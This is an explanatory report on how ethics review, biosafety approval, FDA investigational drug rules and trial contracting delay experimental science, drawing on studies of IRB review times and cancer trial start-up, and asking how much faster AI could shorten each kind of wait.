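# Ethics review, biosafety approval and trial regulation as delays on experimental science, and whether faster AI could shorten them

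## Which approvals an experiment needs and what the waiting consists of

In most countries, scientists may not experiment on people, on many kinds of animal or with dangerous organisms until somebody outside the project has agreed. In the United States, that is usually a committee at the scientist's own institution and, for a new drug, also the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that regulates medicines. These approvals exist because earlier experiments hurt people or animals, or because scientists feared that later ones might. They also take time. Artificial intelligence is now taking over more of the reading, designing and analysing in science, and Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, and the biotechnology writer Ruxandra Teslo have both discussed whether approvals will still take as long if that work becomes many times faster.

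### From the laboratory to the first patient

Suppose a university team has used a computer to design a gene therapy for an inherited liver disease and wants to find out whether it works. The therapy is a virus that can no longer multiply and that carries a working copy of a human gene into the patient's liver cells. It needs nearly all the approvals described below, some of which an ordinary pill would not need.

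The team goes first to the institutional biosafety committee (IBC), which in the US reviews work with hazardous organisms and with recombinant DNA, meaning DNA joined together from different sources. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, sets the rules for these committees. Its guidelines on recombinant DNA (NIH, 2024) require at least five members, two of them from outside the institution to represent the surrounding community. The team tells the committee where the DNA comes from, what will carry it and what protein it should produce. The committee checks whether the laboratory's containment, procedures and training match the hazard. The review grew out of scientists' own worry rather than an accident. In 1975 molecular biologists who had paused some of their experiments met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions for resuming them, and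 NIH issued its first guidelines the following year.

An institutional animal care and use committee (IACUC) has to approve an animal experiment before it starts. The committee asks whether the team needs animals, whether it needs as many as it plans to use, and how it will limit their pain. It also inspects the institution's animal research. In 1985 Congress passed a law requiring these committees, four years after police seized monkeys from a laboratory in Silver Spring, Maryland, that had kept them in filthy cages and left their wounds untreated.

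If the mice do well, the trial's sponsor (the company or institution that takes responsibility for it) files an investigational new drug application, or IND, with FDA. The application describes the animal results, the manufacturing and the plan for the trial. At this stage FDA looks mainly at whether the drug is safe enough to try. According to FDA's *IND Application Procedures*, the IND takes effect 30 days after the agency receives it unless FDA orders a "clinical hold", and no investigator may give the drug to a person before then. Much of this control dates from the response to thalidomide, a sleeping pill that caused birth defects in thousands of babies, most of them in Europe. In 1962 Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments, which gave FDA authority over the testing of new drugs in people. The amendments also required manufacturers to prove that a drug works before selling it,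 according to the University of Missouri–Kansas City's history of research ethics.

In the US, an institutional review board (IRB), called a research ethics committee in other countries, must approve research on people before it starts. The board weighs the risks against the likely benefits and checks whether a patient could understand the consent form. This requirement grew out of the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service observed untreated syphilis in several hundred Black men in Alabama for forty years. Its doctors misled the men about their illness and withheld penicillin after it had become the standard treatment. *Effects on Research*, an account by the CDC, the federal public health agency, reports that Congress afterward passed the National Research Act in 1974 and that the federal health department began to require voluntary consent and IRB review for the studies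 it funded. The Belmont Report of 1979 then set out three principles: respect for persons, beneficence (doing good and limiting harm) and justice.

The hospital's steps come last. Its lawyers and the sponsor's agree on a contract, which settles, among other things, who pays if the drug injures a patient. Its finance office agrees on a budget, and its pharmacy and nurses prepare to handle the product. Because this drug is a gene therapy, a biosafety committee also has to approve its use at the hospital. "Trial start-up" usually means everything between finishing the protocol, the document that sets out how the trial will run, and enrolling the first patient at a site.

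### Four kinds of waiting

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the parent department of FDA and NIH, published rough figures for these delays in *Operation Trialblazer* (2026), its plan for speeding up early trials. An average of 380 days pass between a sponsor's request for a preliminary meeting with FDA and the filing of the IND. FDA then has 30 days by law to review the IND. After that, IRB approval, contract negotiation and other requirements can take up to 13 months before the first patient enrols. These figures can't be added into a typical total, because the first is an average and the last is a maximum. HHS also wrote the plan to argue that American trials start too slowly. Even so, FDA's 30 days are less than a tenth of either the 380-day average or the 13-month maximum.

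Those 30 days are a *statutory clock*, a review period whose length a law or regulation sets. This one favors the applicant, because the trial may go ahead if FDA doesn't respond. In 1987, FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* explained the rules and described a process that "gives reviewers little time to decide". FDA may also give permission before day 30, so a faster review can shorten the wait. Faster review can't shorten some other minimum periods. For example, the NIH guidelines apply when a team wants to give a microbe resistance to a drug that doctors use against it, and the microbe is not known to acquire that resistance naturally. The team has to wait while NIH publishes the proposal for at least 15 days of public comment.

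A *queue* is waiting caused by limited staff or meeting dates. HHS reports that sponsors often wait up to 60 days for the preliminary meeting with FDA. At biosafety committees, the queue comes from meeting dates, because the whole committee currently has to approve each proposal and even a simple one waits until the members next meet. More reviewers or more frequent meetings would shorten either queue. When NIH announced an overhaul of biosafety review in September 2025, it suggested that institutions reassess whether their biosafety committees get the same support as the committees for human and animal research.

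*Preparation work* is the drafting, analysis and negotiation that applicants and reviewers do themselves. For the gene therapy, this means writing the IND, the protocol and the consent form, answering the committees' questions and trading drafts of the hospital contract. HHS estimates that agreeing on the budget alone takes from a couple of weeks to several months. Careful preparation also saves time later. A study that HHS cites found that 45% of protocol amendments, the changes a sponsor makes to a trial plan after filing it, were somewhat or completely avoidable.

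*Observation time* is the time a body, an animal or a disease takes to show a result, regardless of the rules. To learn whether mice develop liver damage six months after the injection, the team has to wait six months.

Faster thinking directly shortens only the preparation work. Even there its effect is limited, because budget disputes are partly about who pays, and faster drafting doesn't settle that. Queues get shorter when review capacity grows, which AI could bring about if reviewers used it to get through more files in a week. But AI could also lengthen queues if applicants used it to write applications in days while the number of reviewers stayed the same. HHS describes FDA's reviewers as managing "substantial and growing portfolios". A waiting period set by rule generally shrinks only when somebody changes the rule. Observation time doesn't shrink at all, though researchers can sometimes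 do without the observation.

Most waits include both work and queueing. The 380 days before an IND include drafting, waiting for a meeting and months of animal testing, and HHS doesn't report how long each takes. It does say that much of the delay arises in this period, because sponsors misunderstand what FDA wants to know about manufacturing and toxicity and so generate data that isn't needed yet.

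### Two senses of "fixed"

One of HHS's examples of unneeded data concerns stability testing, in which a manufacturer stores a drug and checks whether it deteriorates. Some companies include more than six months of stability data in their IND, although FDA's guidance recommends only enough to cover the planned length of the first trial, which is often short. A direct test of six months on the shelf has to take six months, but someone with authority can change how many months of data a company must show, and FDA already recommended less than these companies assumed they needed. HHS says FDA believes sponsors could save 6 to 12 months by supplying only what an early trial requires. That is an agency's forecast for its own reform, and nobody has yet measured the saving.

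Animal testing can also be shortened by requiring fewer studies. For small-molecule drugs, sponsors have historically supplied toxicity results from two animal species. FDA now accepts that one species, or a method without animals, could be enough in certain cases. This saves the time the omitted study would have taken, though the remaining animals respond no faster than before. AI is also most likely to cut observation time by making some studies unnecessary. ARPA-H, a federal agency that funds high-risk medical research, is funding computer models meant to predict a drug's toxicity before it reaches people. A good enough model could replace some experiments, but the remaining obstacle would be regulatory, because FDA would first have to agree to accept the model's predictions.

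Authorities do remove such obstacles. Until 2019 the imagined gene therapy would have needed another step, because researchers had to submit gene therapy protocols to NIH, where a national body called the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee could review them individually. Researchers could not have eliminated this step by working harder, but NIH (2019) abolished both the submission and the review with a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Its reason was that other bodies already oversaw this research well.

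In August 2026 NIH published a draft policy, *Request for Comment* (2026), that would replace the recombinant DNA guidelines entirely. One of the main differences it lists is "delegated review", which would let one committee member or a small group approve certain low-risk experiments on the committee's behalf. The present rules forbid this. Those experiments would no longer have to wait for a full committee meeting, and institutions would not need to hire anyone to make the change.

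The draft also adds waits. It extends biosafety review to unmodified disease-causing microbes, toxins and prions, the misfolded proteins that cause some fatal brain diseases. Scientists may now begin some genetic work with harmless microbes on the day they notify the committee, but under the draft they would apparently need a delegate's approval first.

Changing a rule is itself slow. NIH announced this overhaul in September 2025 and is taking comments until 19 October 2026. It planned to publish the final policy in the autumn of 2026 (NIH, 2026, timetable slides), and under the draft the policy would take effect six months after publication. Even on that schedule, the first delegated approval will come at least nineteen months after the announcement. A change can also remove a protection that the rule provided. The 15-day comment period on a drug-resistant microbe gives outsiders time to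 object, and few would manage to if it were cut to an afternoon.

### Experiments that need little or no approval

Much of science needs no approval from any of these bodies, which oversee work involving people, animals, hazardous or genetically modified organisms, and drugs being developed for patients. Proving a theorem or simulating how a protein folds requires no permission. Most chemists can make a new compound without asking a committee, although explosives, radioactive materials and controlled drugs require licences. But a team that tests its software on volunteers, or trains it on identifiable medical records, may well need approval from an IRB.

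The NIH guidelines grade experiments by hazard. They exempt DNA that is outside any cell, organism or virus, unless researchers have packaged it to enter cells. This exempts much of cell-free biology, in which researchers extract the working parts of cells and run them in a test tube. NIH (2012) explained that it exempted work with synthetic DNA if the work was not expected to pose a risk that a committee needed to review, or if it resembled exchanges of genes that already happen in nature. Other safety standards can still apply to exempt work.

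| Experiment | Approval needed before it starts |
|---|---|
| Mathematics, software, simulation | None, unless it involves people or their private data |
| Most chemistry | None from these bodies; licences for some materials |
| DNA in a test tube, outside cells and viruses | None |
| Much routine gene copying in standard laboratory strains of *E. coli* or yeast | None |
| Other genetic work with harmless microbes | None; the scientist notifies the IBC when work starts |
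| Genetic modification of disease-causing microbes | IBC |
| Gene therapy tested in mice | IBC and IACUC |
| New drug given to patients | FDA, IRB and hospital; for a gene therapy, also an IBC |

For the imagined gene therapy, the approvals begin fairly late. The team could compare thousands of designs by computer and test parts of the best ones in cell extracts without anyone's permission, so faster thinking is least constrained at these stages. The team first has to wait for a committee when it wants to build the virus and put it into living cells. The faster it finishes the earlier stages, the larger the share of the project's total time the later waits take up.

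## Ethics review of studies on people

A gene therapy team reaches the IRB near the end of a long series of approvals, but for a psychologist with a questionnaire, or a nurse comparing two ways to dress a wound, the IRB is often the only committee that has to agree. FDA has 30 days to respond to an IND. The federal rules set no deadline or minimum wait for an IRB, so a board may lawfully approve a study on the day it arrives. The wait therefore depends largely on how each institution runs its board. The US has about 2,300 IRBs, according to a report by Congress's auditors, GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023).

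### From submission to approval

The researcher submits the protocol, the consent form and any advertisements for volunteers, usually through an online system. Staff in the IRB office check that nothing is missing and that the documents are consistent. They also check whether other offices must sign off, such as the biosafety committee or the staff who work out which trial costs will be covered by Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans. Then they choose one of three routes for the study.

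"Exempt" studies, such as many anonymous surveys, belong to low-risk categories listed in the regulations. Most institutions still want their IRB office to confirm that a study qualifies. "Expedited" review is for studies that carry no more than minimal risk and use only certain procedures, such as drawing a small amount of blood. One experienced board member can approve such a study without a meeting, though not necessarily quickly. Everything else goes to the full board, which must meet with a majority of its members present, including at least one nonscientist.

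At the meeting the board can approve the study, require changes or turn it down. Boards often ask for changes, many of them small. The researcher revises the documents, sometimes after asking the sponsor to agree to the new wording, and returns them to the IRB office for checking and final approval. The board generally has to approve any later changes to the study too.

### How long reviews take

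A systematic review of 25 studies, covering 631 IRBs and 336 protocols, found that approval typically took between 13 and 116 days. Within a single IRB, the gap between the shortest and longest recorded review averaged 220 days, so a board's average is a poor guide to when a researcher can start. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that campaigns for faster science, describes cases in which IRB processes delayed research by more than a year, including one delay of two and a half years. It picked those cases to argue for reform, so they don't show how common such delays are.

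Some of the spread comes from differences between studies, since a gene therapy trial needs more scrutiny than a diet survey. But boards also take very different amounts of time to review the same study. In *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations*, researchers sent two protocols to boards at universities and state medical associations and collected 34 decisions. No board objected to either protocol. The median wait was 38.5 days, and among the 19 boards that received the first protocol, the time to a final vote ranged from 0 to 130 days.

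Boston University's *IRB Review Times and User Satisfaction* (2026) gives figures for new studies on its medical campus that received a final decision in the third quarter of 2026.

| Route | Reviews | Median days | Range in days | Three-quarters finished within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full board | 9 | 22 | 1–109 | 41 days |
| Expedited | 32 | 5 | 0–108 | 11 days |
| Exempt | 81 | 7 | 0–50 | 17 days |

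Full-board studies spent a median of 21 days in the IRB office and one day with the investigator. There were only nine such studies in the quarter, so one or two slow ones could have moved the median a lot. In 91% of responses to a survey covering the first half of 2026, researchers agreed that the review time was acceptable. But a board that publishes its times every quarter is probably quicker than most.

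Older data from elsewhere show much longer review times. Among all 103 protocols submitted to a large urban Veterans Affairs hospital between June 2009 and May 2011, full-board reviews took a median of 131 days and exempt reviews 82. Investigators who were slow to answer the board's requests caused 80% of the extreme delays. *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?* (Hunter, 2015) reports that applications in the Australian state of New South Wales spent an average of 77 days in review in 2012, 45 with the committee and 32 with the researchers.

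The time a protocol spends in the IRB office includes both reading and waiting. *A multisite study of performance drivers among institutional review boards* (Caligiuri, Allen and colleagues, 2017) timed staff screening and committee review separately for 807 drug and device trials at five University of California campuses. Screening took longer where each staff member handled more protocols. It also tended to be faster where the boards met more often, which suggests that files were waiting for a meeting. Three of the 15 boards accounted for 82% of the unusually slow committee reviews but handled only 30% of the trials.

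Reviews by other offices mattered more. At two of the campuses, half the trials needed three or more of these extra reviews, compared with 15% at the other three. The median approval took 85 days at those two campuses and 58 days at the other three. The gap persisted when Caligiuri and colleagues compared only large late-stage trials, so they suspect that the campuses were interpreting the same policies differently. If they are right, some of the delay came from local habit, and the campuses could remove it without a change in the law.

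The median across the five campuses also fell from 103 days in the first quarter of the study to 62 in the third, while the IRB directors were receiving monthly feedback on their data. Part of that fall may be an artefact of the sample, which included only trials that a board both received and approved during 2014. A slow trial submitted in August was therefore more likely to miss the cut-off than an equally slow one submitted in January.

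All these approval times are counted from submission, so they leave out much of the preparation work. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* (Patel, Stevens and Puga, 2013) followed one hospital-improvement study at 14 sites. The local investigators took an average of 45 days to submit it, and the boards took 14 days to approve it. Patel and colleagues suggest that unclear definitions and conflicting readings of the regulations slowed the investigators. *Ethical Considerations Related to Return of Results from Genomic Medicine Projects* describes a network of genomics projects whose sites spent a median of 60 days preparing their submissions and then waited a median of 32 business days for approval. The site with the quickest approval had already spent several years discussing its plans with the IRB's leaders, among others.

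IRB review is only part of the wait to open a drug trial. At one American cancer center, the IRB process took a median of 47 days, compared with 171 days for the whole process of opening a trial, according to Relias Media's *Challenging conventional wisdom that IRBs delay clinical trials*.

### Putting the investigator in the room

The Medical College of Wisconsin, in Milwaukee, tried to eliminate the correspondence between its review board and investigators. According to Relias Media's *Real-Time IRB Process Reduces Turnaround by 71%*, reviews there had taken 70.6 days even though staff already screened applications thoroughly. Under "real-time" review, the investigator and a colleague attend the board's meeting while the sponsor waits on the phone. If the application says the study will enroll 30 people but the consent form says 40, someone from the team corrects the form during the meeting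 and the board approves the study on the spot. Previously, a mistake like that took a week or two to resolve. Turnaround fell to 20 days, and averaged 18 days in 2019.

The new arrangement lengthened a meeting by only three to ten minutes. Unless the members were also reviewing much less carefully, most of the 50 days saved had been spent waiting for a place on an agenda or for somebody to answer a letter, rather than on deliberation. Much of the remaining time is also waiting, because the Medical College of Wisconsin aims to hold the meeting 14 to 20 days after the IRB receives the study.

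An ordinary study would probably gain less. Investigators volunteered for the pilot, and Medical College of Wisconsin's *Real-time IRB Experiment* required them to have had at least three protocols in the previous two years approved at the first board meeting, with or without changes. These investigators were probably already getting approval faster than average. The college also handles only one real-time study per meeting, because each needs an extra member of staff, so part of the gain comes from a reserved place that it can't offer everyone. The scheme was still running in February 2026, when Medical College of Wisconsin's *Eligibility and Expectations for Real-Time IRB Review* (2026) limited it to projects that a department treats as a priority. Teams also have to finish all the other offices' reviews before the real-time review.

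The size of the reduction is uncertain. The college team's journal abstract gives an overall figure of 40%, not 71%. The two figures may be measured from different starting points, since the team timed reviews both from submission and from the day the IRB received the file. Even if the lower figure is right, scheduling and correspondence made up at least two-fifths of the wait for these experienced applicants, and the college removed that time without any change in federal law.

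### One board for many hospitals

A trial at forty hospitals could once need forty IRB reviews of the same protocol. *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards* (Silberman and Kahn, 2011) examined 52 studies of the burdens that review places on researchers in time, money or restrictions. Boards reviewing identical protocols sometimes asked for different and even competing revisions. Silberman and Kahn judged the evidence too limited to estimate the total burden of IRB review, but found that in multisite research, review by several local boards was likely to be burdensome. In the 14-site study that Patel and colleagues followed, 13 boards reviewed the project independently. Two sites sent it to a full meeting and the rest used the expedited route, while 11 sites required documented consent and three didn't.

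Duplicate reviews may not protect people better. *The IRB Reliance Exchange (IREx)* cites findings that they can make a study less likely to meet traditional ethical standards.

NIH therefore began requiring a single IRB for most of the multisite studies it funds on 25 January 2018. The Common Rule, the regulation that most federal agencies share for research on people, followed on 20 January 2020, according to *Resources to assist in the transition to a single IRB model*. One board now reviews each study, and the other institutions sign a "reliance agreement" accepting its decision. An NIH center paid for a standard agreement, called SMART IRB, so that institutions wouldn't have to negotiate a new one for every study. More than 1,080 institutions and other organizations had signed it by March 2023, according to *Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research* (Green,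 Goodman and colleagues, 2023). The requirement doesn't cover trials that companies pay for themselves, unless FDA adopts its own rule.

Replacing forty local boards with one saves a great deal of labor, but there was reason to doubt that it would save much calendar time. The local boards can work in parallel, so a hospital whose own board was quick saves little time. The new agreements also take time to arrange.

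The evaluations so far are discouraging. More than four years after the NIH policy began, Green and colleagues found that many of the expected benefits had not appeared and that the policy had often moved the burden elsewhere or increased it. *Factors Associated with IRB Review Time in a Non-Federally Funded Study* measured review times at 85 sites that shared one board. The median time to settle local arrangements and obtain the board's approval was longest at sites that used the SMART IRB agreement, though the agreement did not necessarily cause the delay, since slower institutions may have preferred to use it. Midwestern sites completed the local step more than 100 days faster on average. Neither evaluation compares the new system with how the same studies would have fared under the old one, so the net effect on waiting is unknown.

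Min-Fu Tsan, who defends the present system, maintains that the single-IRB requirement has ended the delays from multiple reviews. Pearce (2026), in *Responses to Commentaries on “Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It”*, replies that studies since 2018 show that burdens have persisted or even grown. Pearce has the better evidence on this point, but some of his other figures are weaker evidence than he claims. For example, he cites a median of 216 days between a kickoff call and central IRB approval, but that figure comes from a trial that enrolled trauma patients without their prior consent. Such research must meet special requirements that don't apply to ordinary studies.

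### Counting the lives lost to delay

If a trial finds a treatment that saves lives, patients who fall ill before the result arrives may die for lack of it. In 2011 the physician Simon Whitney and the law professor Carl Schneider proposed a way to estimate how many. Their example was ISIS-2, a trial that gave aspirin and the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase to people having heart attacks. It recruited 17,200 patients in 16 countries between 1985 and 1987. Over five weeks, the two drugs together cut deaths from heart and vascular disease by 42%.

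British doctors could obtain consent by mentioning that the patient would be taking part in research. American patients had to sign a 1,750-word form. Britain recruited 6,000 patients and the US only 400. Rory Collins, one of the trial's leaders, and his colleagues blamed the American consent rules for the difference. Whitney and Schneider turned that argument into a formula:

*lives lost = eligible patients per month × fall in the death rate × months of delay × rise in use of the treatment*

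They assumed that 31% of the 760,000 Americans hospitalized with heart attacks in 1987 were eligible for the treatment, which gives 19,633 patients a month. The treatment prevented 5.6 deaths per 100 patients. If the US had recruited as many patients a month as Britain, the trial would have finished eight months sooner. Use of the treatment rose by about 75 percentage points, from at most 1% of eligible American patients before the trial to 76% in 1998. Hunter gives the product of these figures as 6,538 lives saved. The figures as given here multiply to about 6,597, presumably because they are rounded.

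Whitney and Schneider assume that the delay moved the entire pattern of adoption back by eight months. If so, the loss is the delay times the eventual rise in use, however long doctors took to reach that level (here, ten years).

The estimated number of deaths depends most on the length of the delay. Collins's group put the delay at six months, while Whitney and Schneider calculate that it would be 20 months if the US had matched Britain's recruitment per head of population. Combining these delays with the low and high ends of their ranges for the other factors gives a range of about 3,600 to 20,500 deaths. The estimate covers only American patients, so deaths in other countries would add to it.

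All eight months of delay came from slower recruitment under the consent rules, not from waiting for a committee, and Whitney himself later called the delays "consent-related". Hunter argues that researchers ought to obtain informed consent even if no regulator requires it, so the delay it causes shouldn't be attributed to regulation. That is right about consent in general but less convincing about a 1,750-word form for someone having a heart attack, and Hunter allows that the American requirements may have been too strict.

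Hunter applies the formula to an actual review time, the 77 days from New South Wales, and gets 2,087 deaths, though this combines an Australian delay with the number of American patients. Boston's 22 days would give about 600. Both results assume a treatment as effective as the one in ISIS-2 and a disease as common as heart attacks. Whitney and Schneider acknowledge that such trials are rare. Delaying a trial of a drug that turns out not to work causes no deaths in this way.

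Hunter also objects that researchers work on other projects while they wait, so the total amount of research barely falls. But if every study starts two months late, the same discoveries still reach patients two months late. Whitney and Schneider describe an Australian estimate of the effect of such a delay. About 36,000 Australians were dying of cancer each year, and survival was improving by roughly 1% a year, or 360 people. Two months of ethics review would therefore lead to about 60 more deaths a year. The estimate assumes that all the improvement came from research that Australian committees had delayed, but some of it must have come from research abroad or from causes other than research.

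How much a wait delays the result also depends on whether researchers can make progress on the same project in the meantime. Hunter thinks they usually can. Whitney and Schneider say this has become harder, because boards that once approved studies while the details were still under discussion now want to see everything first, down to the wording of newspaper advertisements.

### What the review prevents

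Whitney and Schneider say a complete analysis would also count the lives that review saves, but nobody has measured that number or has a good estimate of it. The Astral Codex Ten blog, reviewing Whitney's later book, says the stricter system in place since the 1990s probably prevents fewer than ten deaths a decade and causes tens of thousands. The figure for deaths caused depends on reasoning like the ISIS-2 calculation.

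Studies on people carry real dangers, and review boards can miss them. In 2001 Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old volunteer, died of respiratory distress and organ failure after taking part in an IRB-approved asthma study at Johns Hopkins. She had inhaled a chemical that the FDA had not approved for that use.

Hunter's best evidence of the harms that boards prevent is indirect. Researchers read ethics committees' decision letters and inferred what would have gone wrong if the studies had gone ahead unchanged. Most of the harms were fairly minor. Some corrections protect the science as much as the patient. At one real-time meeting in Wisconsin, a pharmacist on the board noticed that a trial planned to disguise its drug by covering the infusion bag, but the drug had to come in a bottle. Decision letters don't include studies that researchers never proposed because they knew a board would refuse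 them. If review works mainly by deterrence, as it might after Tuskegee, counting corrections will miss most of its benefit.

Even good records wouldn't settle every case. Hunter describes an international study whose New Zealand investigators complained that an ethics committee was overzealous. The committee may have been obstructive, or the only one to notice a risk.

The lack of evidence is an old complaint. Hunter quotes a researcher who wrote in 1975, nine years after the US introduced IRBs, that nobody had sufficiently evaluated them. In 2023 GAO recommended that the two federal agencies that oversee IRBs look for ways to measure how well they protect people, because neither agency had assessed this. One of the agencies was aiming for only three or four routine inspections a year.

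Speed can also be a sign of poor review. *A Central Institutional Review Board for Multi-Institutional Trials* (2002) cites federal inspectors who concluded that boards had to "review too much, too quickly, with too little expertise". Caligiuri and colleagues, who saw approval times fall in California, didn't try to define a good review, and warn that a rapid assessment of risks and benefits isn't necessarily done well. Without a measure of review quality, nobody can tell whether a board that approves studies in 20 days protects people as well as one that takes 70.

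## Opening a cancer trial at an American hospital

In the early 2000s, David Dilts, a management researcher, and Alan Sandler, an oncologist, studied how the Vanderbilt-Ingram Cancer Center in Nashville, Tennessee, opened trials. The whole process took a median of 171 days, and IRB review took a median of 47. Dilts told Relias Media that before he started, almost everyone blamed the IRB for holding up trials. He found that contracts were more often the problem.

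### Where Vanderbilt's 171 days went

In *Invisible Barriers to Clinical Trials*, Dilts and Sandler (2006) examined records of more than 200 protocols that Vanderbilt and its affiliated community practices handled between January 2001 and June 2005. IRB review was the fastest of the three main reviews. Scientific review took a median of 70 days, and contract and grant review took a median of 78.5 days.

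The National Cancer Institute (NCI), the part of NIH that funds cancer research, requires scientific review at the cancer centers it designates. A committee of the center's own specialists judges whether the trial is well designed and worth running. Much of the review time is spent on correspondence. In one group of cancer trials, the median review time was 35 days when the committee approved the protocol at its first decision and 116 days when it needed three decisions.

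Opening a trial at Vanderbilt took more than 110 steps and involved 27 groups. Dilts and Sandler judged that about half the steps added no value, and that fewer than a third of the IRB's steps added anything to the final protocol. As an example of a wasted step, Dilts described staff who might spend a day copying each protocol 25 times and sorting the copies into envelopes instead of sending one email. But judging review steps by what they add to the protocol undervalues the reviewers' work, because a safety check that finds nothing wrong leaves the protocol unchanged.

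The number of steps also did not reliably predict the wait. The community practices needed fewer than 60 steps but took a median of 191 days to open a trial, though that estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 119 to 269 days).

### Why the medians don't add up

The medians for the three reviews add up to 195.5 days, more than the 171 days for the whole process, most likely because some of the reviews overlapped. A hospital's lawyers can negotiate a contract while the IRB reads the consent form, and those days count toward both reviews but only once toward the total.

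Adding the median times for each step can give the wrong median total, even when one step follows another. Suppose three trials spend 10, 20 and 90 days in scientific review, and then 90, 10 and 20 days in contracting. The median for each step is 20 days, and the two medians add up to 40. But the trials take 100, 30 and 110 days in total, so the median total is 100 days.

Because IRB review overlaps with other steps, speeding it up may not open a trial any sooner. If IRB review takes 47 days and contract negotiation, started the same day, takes 78, instant IRB approval would save no time. Dilts warned hospitals that halving IRB review time would not let them open studies twice as fast.

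He thinks investigators blame the IRB because they notice its delays more than delays over the contract. They have to answer the IRB's comments themselves, while somebody else negotiates the contract.

Norman Goldfarb, who edited a journal on clinical research practice, disagreed. He cited one month of 2007 data from Quintiles, a company that runs trials for drugmakers. At sites with a local IRB, contracts took 121 days and the regulatory process took 157. At sites that used a central IRB, they took 28 and 44 days. In both groups the regulatory process took longer than the contract, the opposite of what Dilts found. But a central IRB doesn't negotiate a hospital's contracts, so the fourfold difference in contract times suggests that the sites with local boards were slower in general.

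Goldfarb's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that staff who have just missed an IRB meeting, and know that the next is four weeks away, have little reason to hurry the contract. Some of the 78.5 days at Vanderbilt may therefore have been idle time that a faster IRB would have eliminated, but timing each step separately can't show whether this was the case.

### Trials designed by a network

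Many large cancer trials in this period came from cooperative groups, which were NCI-funded networks of hospitals that ran trials together. Dilts's team counted more than 300 steps in opening a trial at one of them, the Cancer and Leukemia Group B. *Activating & Opening Oncology Clinical Trials*, a set of slides Dilts and Sandler prepared for NCI, reports that the group's 13 late-stage trials took a median of 784 days from receipt of the idea to activation. At another group, 28 trials took a median of 808 days.

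Each hospital then needed its own approvals, and the median time to get them ranged from 116 to 252 days across four cancer centers. All these figures are probably too low, because Dilts and Sandler counted only trials that eventually opened.

Their slides break down the 975 days that one trial took. The cooperative group accounted for 399 days, the NCI office that oversees such trials for 282, the trial's chair for 171, and the central IRB for 123, about an eighth of the total.

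Dilts and Sandler also simulated improvements to the system. The average time fell from 837 days to 792 when only the cooperative group improved, to 653 when only the NCI office did, and to 253 when both did. This is only a model, but the pattern makes sense if protocols go back and forth between the two organizations, since the slower one can hold up the other at every exchange.

Many of the trials that hospitals worked to open enrolled few or no patients. At the four cancer centers, between 21% and 34% of trials enrolled nobody, and more than half enrolled fewer than five patients. Dilts and Sandler's advice included "Just Say No". A scientific committee that rejected more of these trials early would turn away some investigators but shorten the queue for everyone else.

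### Contracts and budgets

The Vanderbilt and cooperative-group figures are about twenty years old, but hospitals and sponsors still struggle with contracts. The Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative (CTTI), a partnership that works to improve trials, found that the wording of sponsors' contracts varies considerably. According to CTTI's *Expert Meeting on Site Metrics for Study Start-Up*, the parties argue over who pays for a patient's injuries, who bears the cost of lawsuits, who owns any inventions, what must stay confidential and who may publish the results. Some of these clauses protect people outside the negotiation. An injury clause can determine whether an injured patient has to pay for treatment, and a right to publish makes it harder for a sponsor to hide unfavorable results.

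Hospitals and sponsors argue separately over the budget. University of Rochester Medical Center's *Study Start Up Manual* (2026) includes charges for IRB review, laboratory start-up, recruitment and the staff time that each protocol amendment takes. CTTI reports that hospitals often feel underpaid, while sponsors complain of overheads and fees they hadn't planned for. It also heard that a potential blockbuster drug or a prominent investigator can motivate the parties. If so, some of the delay on ordinary trials comes from their low priority rather than from difficult terms.

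In a survey of drug companies and the contract firms that run trials for them, about 11% of the hospitals and clinics selected for a trial never opened it (Harper, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2017, *Tufts CSDD-goBalto Site Selection Market Research (START II)*). Respondents blamed budget and contract problems for roughly half of those failures.

Harper and colleagues also asked whether technology had saved time in finding, choosing and opening sites. About 19% of respondents reported large savings, 52% small ones and 23% none, while 7% said they had lost time. goBalto, which commissioned the survey, sold software for this purpose, so it had no reason to play down the savings. The software of 2017 could track a negotiation but not conduct one, so the answers are little evidence of what newer AI could do.

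### Ninety days as a target, and recent times

NCI recommends that centers activate a trial within 90 days. HHS contrasts this with "some data" showing activation times that "well exceed 160 days". One of its two sources, a commentary by the Association of American Cancer Institutes, AACI (2023), cites a 2018 survey in which 61 cancer centers reported a median of 167 days. That is close to Vanderbilt's 171 days more than a decade earlier, though one center can't represent all 61.

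More recently, *Evaluating the impact of delayed study startup on accrual in cancer studies* (Ratnayake, Do and colleagues, 2025) similarly reported that start-up can take six months or more, twice the NCI target.

The fullest recent figures come from Friends of Cancer Research's *Fast to Start, Slow to Scale*, which uses data from eight drug companies on the large cancer trials they ran worldwide between 2020 and 2025 to support drug approvals. The first American hospital opened the trial a median of 124 days after the company approved the final protocol, faster than in any other region. The median for hospitals outside the US was 308 days. But opening the trial at three-quarters of the planned American hospitals took another 309 days, compared with 34 to 126 days elsewhere. The companies blamed long budget negotiations, repeated local reviews and short-staffed hospitals.

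The first American hospital to open a trial is probably one of the fastest in the country, so 124 days is a poor guide to how long the fortieth will take. A trial that needs only one or two hospitals can avoid most of this delay, but one that needs hundreds of patients usually can't.

Some of the time it takes to open a trial passes after the reviews are over. In data that AACI collected from its members, a median of 50 days separated the last major step from the day the trial opened. *Accelerating start-up cycles in investigator-initiated multicenter clinical trials* reports that, in trials that followed a 90-day plan, hospitals met their deadlines for IRB review and contracts more often than their deadlines for the research team's own paperwork, such as training certificates and lists of who would do which task.

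The hospital then has to find a patient. The companies that Friends of Cancer Research surveyed took a median of 93 days to enroll the first American patient.

### Before the 30 days begin

HHS reports an average of 380 days between a sponsor's request for a preliminary, or pre-IND, meeting with FDA and the filing of the IND. It gives no source for the figure, which presumably comes from FDA's records. The shortest and longest intervals differed by almost 700 days, which HHS attributes to the variety of drugs and to differences in sponsors' regulatory experience.

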